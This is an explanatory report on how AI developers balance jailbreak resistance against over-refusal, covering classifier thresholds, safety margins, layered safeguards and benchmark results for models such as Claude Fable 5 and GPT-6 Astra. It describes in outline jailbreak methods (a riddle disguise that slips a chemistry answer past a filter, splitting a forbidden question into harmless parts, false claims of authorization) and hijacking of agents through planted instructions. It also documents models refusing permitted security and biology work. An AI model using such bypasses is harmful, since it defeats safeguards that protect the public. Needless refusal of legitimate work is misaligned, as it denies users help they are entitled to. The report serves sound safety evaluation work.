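# How AI developers trade jailbreak resistance against over-refusal, and whether the result matches the risk of catastrophe

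## What are jailbreaks and over-refusals, and why are they linked?

Companies sell access to large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. These AI systems answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks on a user's instructions. The knowledge that makes them useful to a hospital laboratory or a network administrator is also useful to someone who wants to grow a pathogen or break into the network. Developers therefore add safeguards that withhold some kinds of help. A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one, and reducing one error often increases the other.

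A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, gives a mild example in which a user who wants to know how to make hydrochloric acid asks for the answer to a riddle about "winter's breath". The model replies in the same metaphors, so a filter that checks only the reply finds nothing about chemistry. Many jailbreaks work for only one narrow type of blocked request, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of them without the attacker having to redesign it each time.

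Developers often report jailbreak resistance as an attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts in a given test that obtain the blocked help. Interpreting the rate requires knowing how the test was run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, includes one set of jailbreak scores from attacks on the model alone, without the other safeguards that protect it in ordinary use.

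Over-refusal is the opposite error, a false positive in which the safeguards block or decline a harmless request. A programmer who asks "How to kill a python process" wants to stop a running program, but the words resemble a question about killing an animal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this prompt to show how training a model to reject more toxic requests can also make it reject requests that only look toxic. Instead of refusing a blocked request, some systems use a fallback, which hands it to a less capable model than the one the customer chose. In the launch week of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

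### The layers of a deployed system

A request to a commercial model passes through several safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists them in the order a user meets them: refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and detection after the fact.

As a first safeguard, the developer writes a policy on what the model should decline, then trains the model on examples until it declines such requests itself. OpenAI also trained Astra on jailbreak attempts, so that it would refuse disguised requests as well as plain ones. OpenAI gave the model a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company switches on for accounts it rates as higher risk.

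A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A prompt that fools the main model still has to get past the classifier, and for biology OpenAI trains the two separately so that they fail on the same prompts less often. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5. Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computing power, so developers screen traffic with a smaller one first. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a small detector reads the main model's internal activity as it writes and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. OpenAI's version first runs a fast check of whether the topic is biology or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats.

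Account monitoring comes last and covers attacks that no single message reveals. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes how an attacker can break a forbidden question into mundane ones that a model will answer individually. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that looks for such patterns by summarizing individual interactions, then searching the summaries for signs of misuse by the account as a whole. The developer can respond with closer monitoring, tighter limits or a ban.

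This layer also makes both kinds of error. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million accounts banned for policy violations of every kind in the first half of 2026, and 42,000 bans reversed after 398,000 appeals. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where defenders and attackers do similar work. A ban also comes after the model has answered, which is too late if the attacker needed only one answer.

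### Scores, thresholds and the safety margin

Classifiers of this kind give each request x a score f(x), which is higher for requests that look more like attacks. The developer chooses a threshold θ, and the system blocks the request if f(x) ≥ θ. The miss rate is the share of attacks that score below θ. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that score at or above θ.

Some harmless requests score higher than some attacks, so no threshold θ can separate the two groups without errors. Lowering θ blocks more attacks, but it also blocks the harmless requests with scores in the same range, and raising θ lets both through. Plotting the miss rate against the false-positive rate for every possible θ gives a curve, and the developer can only choose a point on it unless the classifier changes.

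One way to choose a threshold is to fix the over-refusal rate first and let that determine the jailbreak resistance. For their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how hard each system was to jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests "that we know are likely benign". Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin. The margin allows for the classifier's uncertainty near the boundary and gives some protection against jailbreaks. A disguise that slightly lowers a request's score may work only for requests in the margin, which are of little use for an attack, while the dangerous requests stay blocked. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable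 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that the false positives would frustrate users.

### Why biology and cybersecurity are hard cases

The overlap between attacks and harmless requests is widest in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful purposes. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a model to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. The user may be the company's own engineer or an intruder starting a breach. Both can type exactly the same words, and if they do, no classifier that reads only the words can tell them apart.

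Asking users to state their purpose does not solve this, because attackers can lie. Linder and colleagues found three leading models that refused to carry out a set of actions, then complied when a request for the same actions had a different preamble.

Biology has the same difficulty. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher could ask it, or someone trying to make a virus evade immunity. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out.

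Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), even though security professionals develop exploits every day. The classifiers should allow benign work, such as debugging and installing patches. The fourth group, low-risk dual use, falls between these and includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these requests as part of the safety margin.

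Whether a model should refuse a request can depend on uplift, the help it would give an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to withhold help in finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, but to help find those that many models can. Fable 5 should therefore refuse fewer of these requests as competing models improve, even if its own abilities stay the same.

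Developers can use information from outside the conversation to distinguish between people who send identical messages. Under trusted access, a developer sets looser limits for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. For everyone else, it still applies a threshold to the text.

### An example with 100 million requests

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, which strongly affects the mix of attacks and harmless requests that a classifier blocks. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose that a model receives 100 million requests and that 1 in 10,000 is an attack. Suppose also that its classifier misses 1% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests.

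| | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99,990,000 | 999,900 | 98,990,100 |

The classifier is right 99% of the time about either group, and yet about 99% of its blocks are mistakes: 999,900 out of 1,009,800. The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply to a related problem, is

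share of blocks that are correct = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of requests that are attacks, T the share of attacks that the classifier catches, and F its false-positive rate. When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless F is tiny too.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, states the same point as a minimum for the ratio T/F. If 1 case in 100 is true, a true case must be at least 99 times as likely to be flagged as a false one for half of the flags to be correct. The classifier in the example has a ratio of exactly 99. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, the ratio must be at least 9,999, so a classifier that catches 99% of attacks can flag only about one in 10,000 harmless requests.

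Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on detectors of hijacked AI agents. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in material that the agent reads. With 2% of sessions under attack, far more than in the example, one detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, even though it had scored respectably on a standard measure that ignores how rare attacks are.

A threshold can be reasonable even if a high proportion of the requests it blocks are harmless. Blocking a million questions about homework and debugging might be justified to stop 9,900 attacks, if some of those attacks could kill people. A more informative measure is how many more harmless requests a stricter threshold would block for each additional attack it stopped. Suppose a stricter threshold would halve the miss rate to 0.5% but raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. It would stop 50 more attacks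 and block about 2 million more harmless requests. That is about 40,000 harmless requests blocked for each additional attack stopped, compared with roughly 100 for each attack stopped at the original setting.

The figure of 100 successful attacks also needs careful interpretation, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a persistent attacker learns from failures. Account monitoring may also stop the attacker early. The average is least accurate for universal jailbreaks, since a classifier that misses 1% of attacks overall may miss nearly all of those that use one particular method.

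### A different threshold or a better classifier

This arithmetic is for a single fixed classifier. A better classifier separates the two groups more cleanly, which gives the developer a new curve and can lower both errors. The riddle about hydrochloric acid works against a filter that reads answers in isolation, so Cunningham and colleagues built one that reads each answer alongside the request. With further changes, their final system refused 0.050% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073% for its predecessor. Paid attackers also found serious weaknesses in it about a quarter as often per attempt as in the predecessor.

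It can be hard to tell from outside whether a safeguard has improved or only its threshold has changed. OpenAI cautions that some of the higher jailbreak-resistance scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. In June 2026 Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier to block one reported bypass. The new version stopped that technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. The biology update of August 2026 instead reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic attributes the reduction to a classifier that was better at distinguishing benign requests from dual-use ones, and reports that it still "generally" fired on harmful content. Without miss rates from before and after the update, readers cannot work out how much of the reduction came from better discrimination and how much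 from a looser threshold.

Comparisons between models have a similar limit. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance. We would expect this if each model had its own tradeoff between the two, with some models doing much better than others. Tightening any one model's threshold could still make it refuse more harmless requests.

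Better classifiers take time to build. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. At release, a developer therefore has to choose a point on the trade-off curve its existing classifiers allow. Wybitul lists business priorities, technical limits, liability and regulation among the factors that determine this choice. Customers notice over-refusals every day and can switch to a competitor. Much of the harm from a successful attack is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the developer and its customers. Developers and regulators also set catastrophic-misuse thresholds, which are levels of capability or expected harm at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. The commercial question is where a company that earns its revenue from answered requests will set its classifiers, and whether that setting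 will be close to what the risk of catastrophe warrants.

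## How many harmless requests are lost when jailbreak resistance rises?

How strict a developer makes its safeguards depends partly on how many more harmless requests are refused with each increase in strictness. Many tests measure only successful jailbreaks or only refusals of harmless requests, or measure the two on different versions of a system. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published the results of an outside test that measured both.

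### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half as many got through. OpenAI reports that Astra also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with about 1% for Sol.

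The requests came from SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model called Beam, describes a version of the benchmark with 398 high-risk requests and 144 harmless ones. Some of the harmless ones are safe questions about sensitive topics, which models are more likely to refuse unnecessarily. If SecureBio used the same set for Astra, the new safeguards blocked about 66 more high-risk requests and about five more harmless ones. An increase of five is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

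If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, at SecureBio's rates Astra would refuse about 2,200 more harmless biology requests than Sol for each additional dangerous request it stopped. The real number is probably lower, because most biology questions are further from dangerous topics than the ones in the benchmark.

BioTIER tests which requests the safeguards refuse under a given policy. It does not test whether disguised requests can get past them, but OpenAI's own jailbreak tests also show large gains for Astra. BioTIER treats all answered requests alike, although SecureBio noted when it assessed Sol that some of these answers were riskier than others.

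OpenAI ran its own biology tests on the model without the classifiers that normally run alongside it. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better in every row.

| Type of biology request | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe response | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe response | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | No over-refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

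If we read the scores as shares of requests, unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% with Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while over-refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls the increase a "slight regression in overrefusals". Astra is better than GPT-5.5 in all three rows, so OpenAI reduced both errors over the longer period, but between Sol and Astra it accepted more over-refusal in exchange for safer answers.

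OpenAI also reports that Astra made fewer errors of both kinds in its general safety tests, which use difficult conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use. This is compatible with the biology results because the general tests cover many subjects, so a model that refuses fewer harmless requests on other sensitive subjects can have a better average even if it refuses more biology questions. The general tests also leave out the classifiers, which in biology block some help that the model itself would give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. The classifiers explain at most part of the difference, since over-refusal of biology questions also rose when OpenAI tested the model without them.

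Results from other models suggest that a developer can make a model refuse many more dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, covers 52 models. Their compliance rates on dangerous requests differed by more than 90 percentage points, yet most answered the large majority of harmless questions. Beam refused far more high-risk requests than most of the models tested alongside it and still answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 97.7% to 100% for the others.

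In 2024, Cui and colleagues introduced OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, and found that models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. The 2026 audit of 21 models found almost no such correlation. The difference may come from better training, or from different models and prompts.

### Which defences cause the most refusals

Researchers isolate the effect of a defence by adding it to a model and measuring what changes, because comparisons between companies' models mix the effects of training, classifiers and policy. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences this way on six small open models. The table gives some of the results for one of these models, Mistral-7B. The "tricky" questions are harmless but contain alarming words, and the ordinary questions come from real users.

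| Defence | Unsafe questions answered | Tricky harmless questions refused | Ordinary questions refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Model examines the request before answering (Self-Defend) | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% |
| Model analyses the user's intention first | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Added safety instructions (PriorityGoal) | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 48% |
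| Separate model checks the answer (LlamaGuard) | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% |

Self-Defend stopped almost every unsafe question, but it also made the model refuse two thirds of ordinary questions and left it unable to do multi-step arithmetic. Counting only refusals would miss some of the damage from such defences. Another defence, which analyses the user's intention, raised refusals only slightly but cut the share of maths problems solved from 55% to 1%.

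The filter for unusual text had the worst trade-off, refusing 43% of ordinary questions and stopping hardly any unsafe ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filter because Zhang and colleagues measured safety with plain unsafe questions, while its designers built it to catch jailbreaks that contain strange text.

The results also varied with the model. Added safety instructions gave the best balance on Mistral-7B, but on a Llama model they raised the share of unsafe questions answered from 7.5% to 25.6%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a defence will have the same effects on a new model.

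### The cost of stacking filters

How much protection several layers of safeguards add depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that see the same input:

share of attacks that pass both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each safeguard misses on its own, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. That share rises to 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

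Adding safeguards can block more harmless requests, because a request gets an answer only if every safeguard lets it through. Two filters that each block 5% of harmless requests block 10% together if they block different requests, but only 5% if they block the same ones.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. The model alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With all seven safeguards it refused 83, including 23 that it had answered when each safeguard was used alone. Some of the safeguards change the model's instructions or input instead of simply blocking requests, and testing them separately did not predict their combined effect. With all seven in place, the model also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench.

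Most of these refusals of harmless requests did little to stop attacks. Without safeguards, about 74% of attacks succeeded. One safeguard, a separate classifier that reads requests and answers, reduced this to 3% on its own, with 26% of the harmless prompts refused. Adding the other six safeguards brought attack success to about 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the classifier, those six refused 82% of the harmless prompts and still let 57% of attacks through.

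A different type of automated attack got past the classifier 19% of the time, which made the case for a second layer stronger. A developer that had tested only the first type would have overestimated how well its best safeguard worked.

These percentages should not be applied to Claude or GPT, because companies tune their layers to work together and could not sell a model that refused 83% of harmless prompts. But the experiment shows that a developer has to test the assembled system, because adding up the error rates of its parts can misstate both how many jailbreaks it lets through and how many harmless requests it refuses.

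### Methods that reduce both errors

Anthropic's work on classifiers shows how much a developer can improve the trade-off by changing the method. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on thousands of example conversations, which a language model generated from written rules describing harmful and harmless content. For example, the rules on chemical weapons listed purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless. Listing harmless categories was essential to limiting over-refusal because it gave the classifiers examples of what to let through.

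The first prototype was very hard to jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

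For the next version, the team expanded the list of harmless content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. It tested this version only on chemical weapons. In a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against the model without classifiers and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

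Combining the best results of the two versions would be wrong. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were against the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. The usable version faced only automated tests and covered a narrower subject. When the team applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons topics, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

The successor by Cunningham and colleagues went through several designs, and human attackers tested each one. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute use is relative to that of the previous generation's classifiers.

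| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier screening for a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

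Reading the request and the answer together roughly halved both errors but used more computing power. The next design kept those gains with a fraction of the computing power. The final design used even less and was apparently harder to jailbreak, but it refused slightly more ordinary requests than the previous two.

The evidence for that last gain in resistance is weak. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and if attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would have been roughly 12%. The reduction in the amount of computation is much more certain.

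Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rate of 0.05% is only about a third lower than the rate for their own version of the older design. The improvement looks more than sevenfold when they compare their rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper.

These rates are averages over ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. An average of 1 refusal in 2,000 requests could mean several refusals a week for a chemist and almost none for a novelist. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their detector of internal activity, when used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

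OpenAI changed how it trains the model itself. Under the older approach, the model learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question about setting off fireworks material from a distance, but refused a version that asked for the same information and sounded more suspicious.

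Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During training, one grader gives each answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score h on the same scale, and the reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, which gives it a reward of 0.2. An answer that explains the general principles but omits the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it isn't helpful. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety policy allows. GPT-5 withheld the specifications when asked the neutral fireworks question, but it pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

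Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic to compare two models that differed only in whether they were trained on safe completions. The model with this training gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe as the other on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and its mistakes were less severe.

Part of this improvement comes from a change in what counts as a refusal. A virologist who needs the omitted detail still doesn't get it, even though the model gives a polite and informative answer. A test that looks only for outright refusals would miss these cases. SecureBio's test catches some of them because it counts an answer as a "soft" refusal if a jury of models judges that it does not really address the question.

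### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

An attack success rate depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight types of attack on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each, and judged the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gives the answer a risk score. The third judge, a language model, checks whether the answer is specific and convincing, and it was the strictest of the three for some attacks.

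In the most extreme case, one type of attack had a mean success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language model. The attack stopped the models from refusing but rarely made them helpful. One model only restated the request in 31 of 50 answers. Across all eight types of attack, the mean success rates were 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%, respectively.

No judge was consistently the strictest. For another type of attack, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and the language model found 56. We can't know how often each judge was wrong without careful human labels for each answer. Human attackers can also exploit a judge. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best-scoring reports in their contest mostly scored well by satisfying the grading scheme rather than by getting past the classifiers.

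The number of attempts affects an attack's measured success rate as much as the choice of judge does. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks, each at its usual settings, and found that the first succeeded on 64% of requests and the second on 32%. When they allowed each up to five answers per request, which was fewer than usual for the first attack and more than usual for the second, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the number of answers does not explain the whole reversal.

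They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, the language-model judge found no harmful answers. When it answered each one 100 times, with the normal amount of randomness, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A rough check by hand gave a figure of 42%.

Measured attack success also depends on the choice of prompts. Sharma and colleagues tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had ordinary safety training but no classifiers. Attack success was about 14% on prompts from their contest and 86% on automatically generated jailbreaks. Many contestants had reworded the questions so much that even a model trained never to refuse gave a successful answer only 16% of the time. For the generated jailbreaks, the researchers had removed prompts that failed against such a model, and they counted less detailed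 answers as successes. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has a different bias. It consists of prompts designed to defeat the company's older models, so those models were bound to score badly on it.

Over-refusal rates depend just as much on the choice of prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their detectors to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. When they added it to Vicuna-7B, the model's refusal rate for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects rose from 8% to 26%. A developer can therefore report a very low over-refusal rate for ordinary traffic while the same system often refuses work requests from researchers in biology or security.

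## What does over-refusal cost a developer?

When a model refuses a harmless request, the user has to reword it, find another tool or give up. The developer loses something only if people then react. Users may complain, appeal or buy from a competitor, independent testers may record lower scores, and people who feel misled may stop trusting the company. Researchers have measured how often models refuse legitimate work, how refusals change test scores and whether users continue a conversation after a refusal, but no developer has published comparable figures for support costs or lost sales.

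### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Since April, it had offered models of this class only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, because they could help attackers. For the general release, it added new classifiers that, according to its launch announcement, cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

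The biology setting was especially strict. Earlier Claude classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research, and its tests showed that the model had become good at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore made Fable 5 fall back on most requests about biology and chemistry. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

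The cybersecurity classifiers covered exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. With the wide safety margin added, they also blocked a good deal of ordinary security work.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and called them "still stricter than would be ideal". Biologists lost little from the fallback compared with a later release, because Opus 4.8 was the best model Anthropic had sold to the general public until that day. But Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 per token, the unit of text by which developers charge, and customers who bought it for laboratory work got little for the extra money.

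### Why the 5% average hides much higher rates

The 5% figure is another average over all kinds of customers. Suppose that biologists and security staff account for 4% of sessions and that 80% of their sessions include a fallback, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The average is then

0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 1% ≈ 4.2%

This would fit Anthropic's figure even though the specialists lost access to the model at some point in four out of five sessions. The numbers are invented because the launch announcement gives no breakdown by profession. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond when the outlet asked for a count of refusals.

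Outside tests give a better idea of the spread. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company with access before the release, ran its usual tests with the fallback switched on and counted the tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), by Vals AI, another benchmarking company, describes tests through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model. Flagged requests there are refused outright unless the customer has enabled the fallback. Vals AI noted "a high rate of refusals" on biology and cybersecurity questions, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the rate as nearly 100%.

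The article also covers Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results. The exam's evaluators had to search Claude Code's logs to find out which model had done the work. A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| What the figure covers | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
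|---|---|
| Customer sessions, from Anthropic's early data | under 5% |
| General work tasks (Artificial Analysis) | 2% |
| Ten tests in an overall index (Artificial Analysis) | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions (Artificial Analysis) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Exam questions in eight subjects (unsigned test) | 36% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | nearly 100% |

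The rate depends mostly on how many of a test's questions are about science or security. In the unsigned test, Fable 5 answered all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Of the 15 questions in each science subject, the classifier blocked 8 on college medicine, 9 on college chemistry, 11 on virology and all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered every question. With so few questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but the classifier clearly did not exempt school-level biology.

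The same test found no blocks in 15 questions on computer security, which seems to contradict Vals AI's result. The results probably differ because the exam questions ask about concepts, while the refusals Vals AI recorded affected tests including Terminal-Bench, where a model has to carry out tasks on the command line.

### Lost work

Specialists began complaining within a day of the launch. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The security researcher Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the model refused to respond to "Hello" and switched to Opus 4.8 at the start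 of nearly every session on the account.

Programmers with no particular interest in security also had trouble. In July, it-daily's *False Positives* reported that the safeguards blocked work in C, C++ and Rust when project files contained ordinary programming terms such as "unsafe" or "hook". Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". These reports show which kinds of work suffered, but not how common the problem was, because people who had no trouble had little reason to post.

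*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures refusals more systematically, although in older models. It analyses 2,390 requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. A program searched the responses for typical refusal phrases and also counted deflections and vague advice.

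The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Contains an attack term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no attack term | 11.2% |
| Mentions authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Does not mention authorization | 11.6% |
| Contains an attack term and mentions authorization | 50.0% |
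| System hardening (closing weaknesses in a system's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests with attack terms 2.72 times as often as those without, and defenders can hardly avoid such terms when they discuss an attack. The models also refused more often when students said they had permission. When the researchers removed the mention of permission from these requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, since attackers pretend to have permission.

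The true rates are probably lower. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50% of them. That sample must have had a much higher share of refusals than the full set, so we can't use it to correct the 12.2%. Some groups are also small. The rates in the table imply that only about 5% of the requests, roughly 125, contained an attack term.

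Not every refusal was clearly a mistake. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. The request was legitimate in the contest, but a developer might well want to block it for the general public. The model refused it, then answered a slightly reworded version, so the refusal inconvenienced the student and would hardly have stopped an attacker.

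A person can reword a refused request, but an automated agent may stop. In the unsigned test of Fable 5, a block produced an error message instead of a fallback. If one agent is directing several others, one such error can halt the whole job.

Where the fallback does work, the loss depends on how much weaker the second model is at the task. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. A user whose long tasks of this kind fell back to Opus 4.8 would therefore lose almost a third of the successes. The two models are closer on exam questions, so a user may not notice much difference there.

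### Lower scores in independent tests

Refusals had little effect on Fable 5's overall rankings. With the fallback on, it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index with 64.9 points, about five more than the best model from another company. It also ranked first on Vals AI's main index with about 75.1%. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, that score fell only to 74.9%, because the index contains few questions on blocked subjects.

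The scores in those subjects fell much further. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% with the fallback and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.6% and ranked 94th. The difference of about 38 points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly.

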